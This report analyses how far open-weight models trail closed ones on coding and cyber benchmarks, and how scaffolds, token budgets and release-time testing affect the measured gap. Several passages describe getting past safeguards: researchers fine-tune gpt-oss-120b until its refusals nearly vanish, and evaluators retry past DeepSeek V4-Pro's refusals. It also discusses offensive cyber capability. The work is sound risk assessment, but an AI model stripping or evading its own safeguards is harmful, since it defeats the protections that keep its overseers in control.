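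An informal forum analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026 found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. It divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually 5 points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossing each one. The longer lag on private benchmarks is consistent with open-weight developers training on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, more than closed developers do.

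The CAISI results for SWE-bench Verified and PortBench fit this explanation, but whether a test is private can't explain all of the variation. Porting a whole tool for PortBench is probably a bigger job than fixing one issue for SWE-bench Verified, where scores also have less room to differ because the models already solve most of the issues. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet DeepSeek V4-Pro was still about 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on it. AISI doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, but it found lags of only 4 and 5 months on the short ones.

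The forum analysis also has weaknesses. Some of its older data came from developers, and an AI model made many of the decisions about which data points to keep, though people overruled some of them. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, which can lower the scores and make the lag look longer. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results.

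Estimates also differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The forum analysis found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. The lags AISI measured got shorter between 2025 and 2026, and yaroslavvb's fell from almost 10 months to between 2 and 3.5. The forum analysis covers many fields and AISI covers only cybersecurity, so both could be right, but neither trend can safely be generalized to all agentic tasks.

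CAISI runs all models in the same ReAct loop, while METR chooses a scaffold for each model after testing on a small set of practice tasks. A shared scaffold can make a model trained for other tools, such as gpt-oss, appear further behind. CAISI measured gpt-oss at 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI reported more than 60% for both sizes of the model with its own tools. OpenAI's figure is close to the 63.0% that CAISI measured for GPT-5, though GPT-5 might also have scored higher with OpenAI's tools.

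A small change in score affects the lag most when closed models have similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 differ by only 2 points. GLM-5.2 was about 4 points behind Opus 4.6, so a better scaffold could plausibly remove most of its lag on that benchmark. The scaffold would have to add 18 points to do the same on PortBench. AISI says its set-up probably understates open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

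The measured lag can depend on the token budget. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 progressed at about the same rate as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If the budget had ended around there, AISI would have matched it with Opus 4.6 and found a lag of 4 months. With the full 100 million tokens, it matched Opus 4.5 instead. A larger budget didn't change the closest matches on the short tasks, so budgets seem to affect the lag mainly when one model can keep making progress after another has stopped. The same token budget also costs less with the open-weight models.

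AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI's trend lines compare Chinese models with American ones. The results overlap because the strongest open-weight models have recently come from China, but the two comparisons measure slightly different gaps. For example, gpt-oss is an open-weight model but falls on the American side of CAISI's comparison.

CAISI also tested recent closed models with some of their safeguards turned off, to measure the most they could do. The public versions may refuse the same cyber tasks, so the capability gap CAISI measured may be larger than the gap in how much help an ordinary user could get. This matters especially for ExploitBench, where neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had safeguards that stopped it from attempting the tasks.

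An open-weight developer may sell access to a model before publishing its weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI launched the model through its own interface and promised the weights by November 4, 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53. Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, so if the weights appear on November 4, the lag on this index will be about six weeks. Until the weights appear, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a closed model. Its high score on a general index is also weak evidence of how it would do on a cyber range.

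## Did open-source scaffolds narrow the gap or raise both sides?

Users of closed models can also use open-source scaffolds, so a better scaffold narrows the gap only if the open-weight model gains more from it than the closed one. Few studies have run both kinds of model in the same two scaffolds. In the best set of matched results, the gap narrowed against one closed model and widened against another.

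### The difference in gains

Suppose that an open-weight model scores O₁ in one scaffold and O₂ in a better one, and a closed model scores C₁ and C₂ in the same two scaffolds. The difference in gains is:

D = (O₂ − O₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

The gap shrinks by D points. If D is negative, the gap grows, even if both models improved. This table uses invented numbers to show three possible outcomes.

| Invented case | Open-weight model | Closed model | Gap | D |
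|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model gains more | 40% → 55% | 60% → 70% | 20 → 15 points | +5 |
| Closed model gains more | 40% → 55% | 60% → 80% | 20 → 25 points | −5 |
| Closed model already had a scaffold as good | 40% → 55% | 70% → 70% | 30 → 15 points | +15 |

In the last case, the closed model's developer had already built an equally good private scaffold, so the public one helps only the open-weight model. The effect of open-source scaffolds therefore depends partly on how good the closed products' scaffolds are.

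Epoch AI's figures of 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and 11 for GPT-5 can't be used directly in the formula, because each is the largest difference found for that model and the two may involve different scaffolds.

### Seven models in the same two scaffolds

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) provides the most useful matched results. Alibaba's Qwen team ran two closed and five open-weight models itself for the report. The table shows how many points each model gained when it ran in SWE-agent, which has purpose-built commands, instead of the shell-only mini-SWE-agent.

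| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | +7.6 | +5.9 | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | +3.0 | +6.8 | +13.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | +3.8 | +1.9 | +5.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | +2.4 | +1.4 | +4.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Open | +4.4 | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Open | −0.5 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
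| Average of the five | Open | +2.6 | +4.1 | +5.9 |

On average, the open-weight models gained more than Opus 4.5 on all three benchmarks (D = +2.2, +4.2 and +4.5) but less than Sonnet 4.5 on all three (D = −5.0, −1.8 and −1.6). Both closed models come from Anthropic, so the scaffold's effect on the gap can change sign even between two models from one developer.

Opus 4.5 was the stronger of the two, and its lead over the best open-weight model is probably what most people mean by the gap. From mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent, that lead shrank from 7.4 points to 4.3 on SWE-bench Pro and by 3 to 4 points on the other two benchmarks. In OpenHands, however, the lead on SWE-bench Verified was 6.4 points, almost the same as the 6.7 in mini-SWE-agent.

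Most of these differences are small compared with the noise. A score of 70% on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 2 points, and D combines four scores, so its standard error for a single pair of models can reach 4 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's gain on SWE-bench Pro is harder to attribute to noise, because it narrowed the model's gap with Opus 4.5 from 17.8 points to 5.6.

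The format of tool calls can also change the gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the Qwen team ran one version of the Terminus 2 scaffold with XML tool calls and another with JSON. The closed models' scores differed by about a point at most between the two. Kimi K2.5 scored 10.6 points higher with JSON, while GLM-4.7 scored 7.8 points lower. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so chance could explain part of these differences.

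Closed models can also be sensitive to format. The Qwen team tested whether models write correct tool calls for five coding scaffolds. GPT-5.2, a closed model, scored from 14% to 84% depending on the scaffold. Among the open-weight models, GLM-4.7 ranged from 0% to 100%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 never fell below 87%.

A small comparison outside software engineering had equally mixed results. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), every model did better in OpenCode than in Aider, which is designed for editing code. The mean score of the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 0.20, from 0.51 to 0.71. Among open-weight models, GLM-4.6 gained more (0.34), while Qwen3-Coder-Next (0.13) and Kimi K2.5 (0.08) gained less.

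### Whether weaker models gain more

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so scaffolds would tend to narrow the gap if they helped weaker models more. Hu and colleagues found that scaffolds helped the strongest models less with fixing issues, but found the opposite on larger tasks. They left out closed models such as GPT and Claude so that others could reproduce their results.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) summarises a study by Starace that tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. At the harder level, the most capable model gained the most, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold.

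*Harness-Zero* (2026) shows how a scaffold can leave weaker models further behind. In its design, a second instance of the model reviews the agent's steps and can replace them. On a task outside software, this design beat a code-only scaffold by 1 point with the closed GPT-5.6 Sol and by 4 points with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it did worse by 1 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 12 points with the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

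Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, D is therefore +3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and −13 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An open-weight model strong enough to use an elaborate scaffold may catch up a little, while a small model that runs on a single graphics card falls further behind.

### Large gains for closed models

Closed models have had some of the largest gains from scaffolds. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that lets a model write its own tools and create subagents during a task. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in real programs, GPT-5 scored 60.2% in an OpenSage agent and 39.4% in OpenHands.

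The OpenHands run used high reasoning effort and the OpenSage run used medium, so effort probably doesn't explain OpenSage's 20.8-point gain. But Li and colleagues took their baselines from public leaderboards, and CyberGym's developers had reported only 22.0% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Settings other than the scaffold must therefore account for some of the variation in published scores.

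Experiments by Li and colleagues give better evidence that the design helped. On 300 CyberGym tasks, performance fell substantially when the agent couldn't create subagents. Its context also filled up more often and had to be summarised an average of 13.1 times per task, up from 6.4. With all features on, the agent wrote 39 tools, some of which generated files in a particular format. Similar tools might help small Qwen models, which had often failed on CyberGym because they couldn't build a valid file. However, even the leading models sometimes tried to use tools and subagents that didn't exist, and weaker models might do so more often.

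The size of the gain varied between benchmarks. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the closed Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.0% in an OpenSage agent and 40.2% in SWE-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.4% with OpenSage and 77.3% with the Droid scaffold, a difference within the reported error. Li and colleagues' main comparisons don't include an open-weight model, so D is unknown for these gains.

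*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested several scaffolds on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission and staff watching throughout. The paper's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that assigns work to subagents and a separate component that checks findings before submission. The table compares three scaffolds, all using GPT-5. CyAgent is the agent from Cybench. More severe and technically difficult findings add more to the total score.

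| Scaffold | Total score | Findings submitted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

GPT-5 outscored five of the study's ten human professionals with ARTEMIS but scored lower than all ten with CyAgent. These are single runs, so the exact scores are uncertain. Much of ARTEMIS's advantage may come from running longer, since Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of its work, while Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours.

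On the short tasks in Cybench, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS seems to help with organising long work rather than with individual security problems. AISI found open-weight models furthest behind on long attacks, so a scaffold like this could affect the gap a lot. But Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS only with closed models, so it is unknown whether it would narrow the gap or widen it.

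### The 79.2% for Live-SWE-agent

AI Tech Connect's *Live-SWE-agent 79.2%*, subtitled "Open Scaffolds Catch Closed Coding Agents", makes a widely repeated claim about the open-source scaffold Live-SWE-agent. It dates the 79.2% score to April 2026 and attributes it to the SWE-bench Live benchmark. The project's web page, *Live-SWE-agent*, instead lists it as a SWE-bench Verified score announced on November 24, 2025. The scaffold was running a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5.

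The score therefore shows that an open-source scaffold could do well with a closed model, but it doesn't involve an open-weight model. The scaffold also probably improved only slightly on a plain one, because the Qwen team measured Opus 4.5 at 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent.

The 79.2% figure is also not in the project's paper, *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports a best result of 77.4%, with Gemini 3 Pro. The scaffold starts as mini-SWE-agent, with added instructions saying that the model can write its own tools as scripts. After each command, it prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. In one run, the model wrote a program to display library catalogue files that it couldn't easily read with shell commands.

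| Model (all closed) | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 points |

On a sample of 50 issues, the much weaker GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it used the tools for the wrong purposes and got stuck in loops. The sample is too small to measure modest effects. GPT-5 mini, for example, lost 2 points on it but gained 3.2 on the full benchmark. But a 30-point drop is too large to be only noise, and a weak open-weight model could have the same difficulty.

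### Developers' own scaffolds

If developers of closed models had much better private scaffolds, open-source scaffolds could narrow the gap by giving everyone else something similar. Guo and colleagues find some support for this in their survey, where scores reported by developers of Claude and Gemini models were 2–4% above the best open-source results. They attribute the difference to choices such as prompts, selection among several attempts and the amount of computation. Anyone with enough money can select among several attempts and use more computation, so this advantage doesn't depend entirely on a better scaffold.

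Direct comparisons show no reliable advantage for model developers' own scaffolds. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 53 tasks from SGLang, a program for running language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. With three runs per task, these differences amount to three and nine attempts out of 159. They don't show that the developers' scaffolds are worse, but they make a large advantage unlikely on this kind of work.

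Open-weight models can also run in proprietary scaffolds such as Claude Code. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models scored 3.3 points higher on average in the open-source OpenHands than in Claude Code, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.133). Claude Code was the best of three scaffolds for the Qwen model.

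A gap can remain even when every model uses the same open-source scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 64% on SWE-Serve, 11 points below Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It matched the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna but cost $7.24 per task, compared with $0.95 for Luna. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, Vals AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 within 2 points of Opus 5 on tasks that take a person less than an hour. Both models scored at least 95% on those tasks, so memorised fixes may have contributed.

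Dan and colleagues compare complete systems on their repaired benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2. The table includes eight of the eleven systems, and its last column covers the 51 hard tasks.

| Model | Weights | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
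| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |

Kimi K3 in a free scaffold with only a shell scored less than 2 points below Opus 5 in Anthropic's own product. The gap is small partly because both models solved nearly all the tasks, with Opus 5 failing four and Kimi K3 failing 16. On the hard tasks, Opus 5 solved 50 of 51 and Kimi K3 solved 45, a gap of almost 10 points. Kimi K3 was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra, which solved one more hard task but scored slightly lower overall.

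These results show that an open-weight model can compete with closed products on this benchmark without a private scaffold. The table has no score for Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, so we can't tell whether the scaffold closed the gap. If Opus 5 scored as well there as in Claude Code, the scaffold would explain none of the remaining difference.

### Missing comparisons

Calculating D requires four scores, but many published comparisons include only two, one for an open-weight model in an open-source scaffold and one for a closed model in its developer's product. The two runs often differ in reasoning effort and budget too.

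Open-source scaffolds also contribute through training, because they produce the trajectories that many open-weight models learn from. A complete set of four scores would not measure this contribution. The Qwen team found that training on more tool-call formats raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, even with the same amount of data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) similarly attributes the model's ability to work in different scaffolds to varied training data.

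D leaves all of this out because it compares fixed weights. Open-source scaffolds may have helped open-weight models more through training than through use. But developers of closed models can train on the same scaffolds and rarely disclose whether they do, so public data can't show which side benefited more.

Better data on fixed weights are easier to get. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which tests how much written instructions help agents, has a suitable design, with six closed and five open-weight models in the same four scaffolds. Full results from this design, with repeated runs and equal budgets, would give D for every pair of models and scaffolds, but only for current models. Measuring how the gap has changed since 2024 would require running models from 2024, including closed ones that developers have since withdrawn, in both old and new scaffolds.

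## Did testing at release understate what open-weight models could do?

Testing at release usually didn't understate what open-weight models could do in software engineering. Developers tested their models in scaffolds that suited the models, and other evaluators often got lower scores from the same weights. Cyber tests at release were less consistent and gave models simpler tools, so they probably understated what some models could do. It is hard to tell by how much, because the clearest attempt to repeat a developer's cyber test with better tools has results only for closed models.

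### What developers reported

Developers have often used a full scaffold for coding tests. DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 in Agentless, and the published score for Qwen3-Coder came from a run in OpenHands. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that V3.2 resolved 73.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified using DeepSeek's internal scaffold.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds a coding test that outsiders can't repeat. More than 50 of the company's engineers contributed about 200 tasks from their own work, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and DeepSeek kept 30 of them. V4-Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 3-point gap to Opus is one task out of 30. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. 52% said yes and 39% leaned towards yes, but they were rating their employer's product.

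GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but CAISI notes that Z.ai published no cyber results for it. Z.ai reported strong coding results, but these don't reliably predict security skills, as SWE-agent-LM's poor results on capture-the-flag tasks showed. CAISI and AISI published their own estimates of GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities in July 2026, after the weights were public.

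Readers had better information about Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results a few days before the planned release of the weights. DeepSeek also included a security benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, in its report on a later model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a score of 62.8% with one attempt per task, while the best model in the comparison scored 74.3%.

Some developers have measured refusals instead of capabilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that recent open-weight releases estimated possible harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests. That rate describes the model as released, but users can train the refusals away. When the researchers, who work at OpenAI, did this with gpt-oss-120b, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities. A reassuring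 result that depends on refusals can therefore understate what people can do with the weights.

### A cyber test repeated with tools

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) tested whether models could exploit flaws in small programs. Software generated most of the programs at random, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tests, a program copies its input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites a neighbouring value. A model scored 0.5 for an input that changed this value and 1.0 for one that changed it to a number in the required range.

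Most models scored zero on these tests. GPT-4 and two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and CodeLlama 70B, did best across all the exploit tests, but none did very well. Meta concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Two researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, thought the tests were unrealistically hard (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). The model received a program's source code in one prompt and had to reply with only the answer. It couldn't write out its reasoning, use code for calculations or try an input to see what happened, all of which a human researcher would do.

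Glazunov and Brand ran the same tests in Naptime, their scaffold for security research. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, let it work for up to 16 steps, and automatically checked any success it reported. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt with up to 20 attempts, to separate the effect of retrying from that of the scaffold. The table shows the scores on the buffer-overflow tests.

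| Model (all closed) | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Glazunov and Brand report an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo to the 1.00 that the model reached in Naptime after several attempts. This figure combines the effects of the scaffold and retrying, but the scaffold contributed most of the gain. With a single attempt, the scaffold raised the model's score from 0.02 to 0.71, while 20 attempts with the original prompt raised it only to 0.20. Every success with the original prompt was partial and worth 0.5, so the score would probably have levelled off at about 0.50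 with more attempts.

The weaker models gained much less, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use such a scaffold, because it has to request the code, write a valid script, run the program and report the result without a serious mistake.

The prompt also made the smaller models seem less capable than they were. Meta's prompt and Naptime's first version both left out the fact that the program had a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

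Naptime helped less on a second set of tests, in which the model had to crash a program by making it misuse memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with 20 attempts in Naptime, but much of this increase had other causes. Adding a checker that reliably detects memory errors doubled the one-attempt score to 0.32 before the model had any tools. The model could also crash some of the programs in an easy way that Meta hadn't intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts was 0.32 using the original prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. With one attempt, it scored 0.26 using the original prompt and 0.32 in Naptime, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than without it.

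Naptime therefore showed that Meta's test had greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do, at least on the simpler problems, but it didn't show the same for any open-weight model. Glazunov and Brand also tried models from Mistral, which has released many open-weight models, but couldn't get the multi-step set-up to work reliably through Mistral's interface. Llama 3 70B might have gained as much as GPT-4 Turbo or as little as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

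### Meta's tests of Llama 3

Meta published its cyber tests of the Llama 3 family a month after the Naptime results. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) cites Naptime as evidence that tools and a scaffold can improve results, but its exploit tests used a single prompt without examples, and it left tools for future work. Llama 3.1 405B scored 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo on these tests, which Meta described as incremental progress.

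Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo without tools, but this was weak evidence that it would have done as well in Naptime, because scores without tools had been a poor guide to scores with them on SWE-bench. Its result with a single prompt could have understated or overstated what it could do with tools.

Another of Meta's tests did use a loop. The model wrote Linux commands on one virtual machine to attack a Windows server on another, and used the output of each command to choose the next. The task followed the stages of a ransomware attack, from exploring the network to keeping control of the target. In 85 runs, the model was good at finding open network services and sometimes identified a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Meta judged that the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 was low.

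Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try prompts that make the model reason or plan in stages, and that users might have more success if they fine-tuned the model, gave it retrieval or put it in an agent framework. VulnBot later roughly tripled the number of penetration-testing tasks that Llama 3.1 405B solved, which supports this caution. Its targets were different from Meta's, so the improvement doesn't measure how much Meta's test understated the model's abilities, but it does show that the weights alone didn't determine the model's failures in a plain loop.

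*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes Meta's test of whether Llama 3.1 405B helped people carry out cyberattacks. Sixty-two employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model and another hour on a similar one with it. They could search the internet both times. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, because results varied widely between participants.

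Everyone used the model in the second hour, so some of the novices' gain could have come from practice. But some participants were short of time in that hour or didn't want to interrupt the model's long answers, which would have hidden a benefit. The study also tested the model only as a chatbot. The volunteers had to read its advice, choose what to try and report back, so the result is weak evidence of what the same weights could do with direct access to tools.

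### OpenAI's search for the worst case

OpenAI tried much harder to find the limits of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify them. OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether such a user could train the model to reach a "High" level of cyber or biological capability, which OpenAI defines as significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm.

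Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one from scratch. They gave gpt-oss-120b a web browser and a terminal with security software installed, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using OpenAI's own training system and the model's highest reasoning effort.

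They tested the result on professional-level challenges that they had kept out of the training set, and on five cyber ranges. To stop the model from looking up solutions, they blocked websites that hosted write-ups or source code for the challenges, and any page that contained a correct flag. They didn't observe any cheating.

The extra training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss outperformed OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had already judged well below the High level in cyber. No model succeeded on the ranges without hints.

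Wallace and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger internal model. They also had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best, much as SWE-TRACE does for software issues. Neither method added more than 4 percentage points. Success rose slowly with repeated attempts, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program but would struggle to hide them on a live system.

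Wei and colleagues raised a Qwen model's success rate by more than 40% for less than $36, which seems to conflict with these results, but their tasks were much easier and their model had more room to improve. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools, and the model had never refused any of the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't help. Browsing helped the trained model make progress in only 4% of its attempts, and in 74% the model didn't try to browse.

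The model's failures suggest that a better scaffold might have helped more than further security training. It often spent too long on slow commands, misread tool formats, gave up on promising approaches or guessed an answer too soon. Wallace and colleagues describe these as general weaknesses in agent work. They acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, and that other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that track progress and delegate tasks to subagents.

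Such a scaffold could have mattered most on the ranges. Incalmo, for example, had raised Claude Sonnet 4's successes on simulated networks from 3 to 37 out of 40. Nobody knows whether gpt-oss would have gained as much. But every model scored zero on the ranges in a simple scaffold, which gives little indication of what the weights could do in a better one.

OpenAI's cyber tests were also limited to contest challenges and simulated networks. CAISI's later evaluation included CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. On that benchmark, gpt-oss scored 42.2%, compared with 50.5% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. The model therefore had some success with real flaws, which the release tests hadn't measured. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because a CVE-Bench score can't be converted into a risk level.

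The study may therefore have understated gpt-oss's cyber abilities but still led to the right decision. OpenAI needed to know whether the model could reach a threshold that o3 hadn't come close to. An error of a few points wouldn't have changed the answer, but a gain on the cyber ranges as large as Incalmo's might have.

### The same weights in other set-ups

A direct way to check whether release-time testing understated a model's abilities is to compare its score with another score for the same model on the same benchmark. Both scores have to come from identical weights, and versions with different weights can share a name. DeepSeek released an update of R1, R1-0528, in May 2025. In CAISI's tests, the original scored 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 16.7% on Cybench, while the update scored 44.6% and 35.5%. Anyone who treated the two as one model would mistake the effect of new training for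 better elicitation.

The table lists pairs of SWE-bench Verified scores that meet this criterion. The first score in each pair comes from the model's developer, except for Kimi K2 Thinking's 71.3%, which appears in *DeepSeek-V3.2* without a named evaluator.

| Model | Published score | Other score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 26.0% | OpenAI's tools replaced with mini-SWE-agent |
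| gpt-oss-20b | 60.7% | 60.4% | Mavrin's reconstruction of OpenAI's tools and message format |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% | 25.4% | Agentless, with one patch chosen from several, replaced with CAISI's plain loop |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | Unnamed scaffold replaced with CAISI's plain loop |
| Devstral Small 2 | 68.0% | 56.4% | Mistral's scaffold replaced with mini-SWE-agent |

In four of the five pairs, the second score is between 12 and 36 points lower, and in the fifth it is almost the same. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the difference is about as large as the biggest effect Epoch AI found when it changed that model's scaffold. None of the five published scores understated what another evaluator achieved.

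But the pairs aren't a random sample. The lower scores come from evaluators who used one plain scaffold for many models, so they had little reason to look for the best set-up for each. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Researchers who try to get more out of a released model often build a new scaffold or train the weights further, and their results are harder to pair with a score from the release.

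One study suggests that a later scaffold can also beat the developer's own. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, run in a scaffold called MemCoder, performed comparably to the best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in January 2026. If that result holds up, the model could probably have scored higher than the 73.1% it got in DeepSeek's internal scaffold. But SWE-bench's issues had been public for years by then, so a gain on them might not carry over to new issues.

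The higher published scores overstate the models for some purposes but not others. A programmer who runs gpt-oss-120b in an ordinary scaffold can't expect to resolve 62.4% of issues. But Mavrin nearly matched OpenAI's figure for the smaller model, so a high score from a tuned scaffold can fairly measure what the weights permit. Similarly, anyone willing to generate several patches and select one could reach DeepSeek-R1's 49.2%, but a single attempt would score lower. The higher number is usually more relevant for assessing risk, because an attacker can choose the scaffold.

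Faults in a benchmark can also hide what a model can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the open-weight model Inkling at 54.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed many of the tasks, then measured Inkling at 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent. The two runs may have used different settings, and some of the removed tasks may have been hard rather than faulty. But the difference of more than 35 points is far larger than any Dan and colleagues found when they changed Inkling's scaffold.

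### How much outside testers might miss

Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to favour a model, but they also have less time to tune a scaffold for it. AISI didn't tune its set-up for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, so it thinks its tests slightly understate what the models can do. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

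AISI judged the understatement to be slight, but its published results don't include a test with a better set-up. A larger token budget on the short tasks didn't change which closed models matched the two open-weight ones, which supports AISI's judgement. But the scaffold can matter much more than the budget. In *SWE-Test*, GLM-5.2 scored almost 32 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. The understatement would be large if AISI's scaffold suited GLM-5.2 as badly as Terminus 2 did, but there might be almost none if it suited the model as well as Claude Code did.

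CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro with a plainer set-up and tighter limits. It used a standard ReAct loop, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for its capture-the-flag challenges. Some of AISI's short tasks had needed at least 10 million tokens, so CAISI's limits may have cut off some attempts that would have succeeded. CAISI applied the same limits to closed models, so the limits could have lowered every score without changing the gap between open and closed models.

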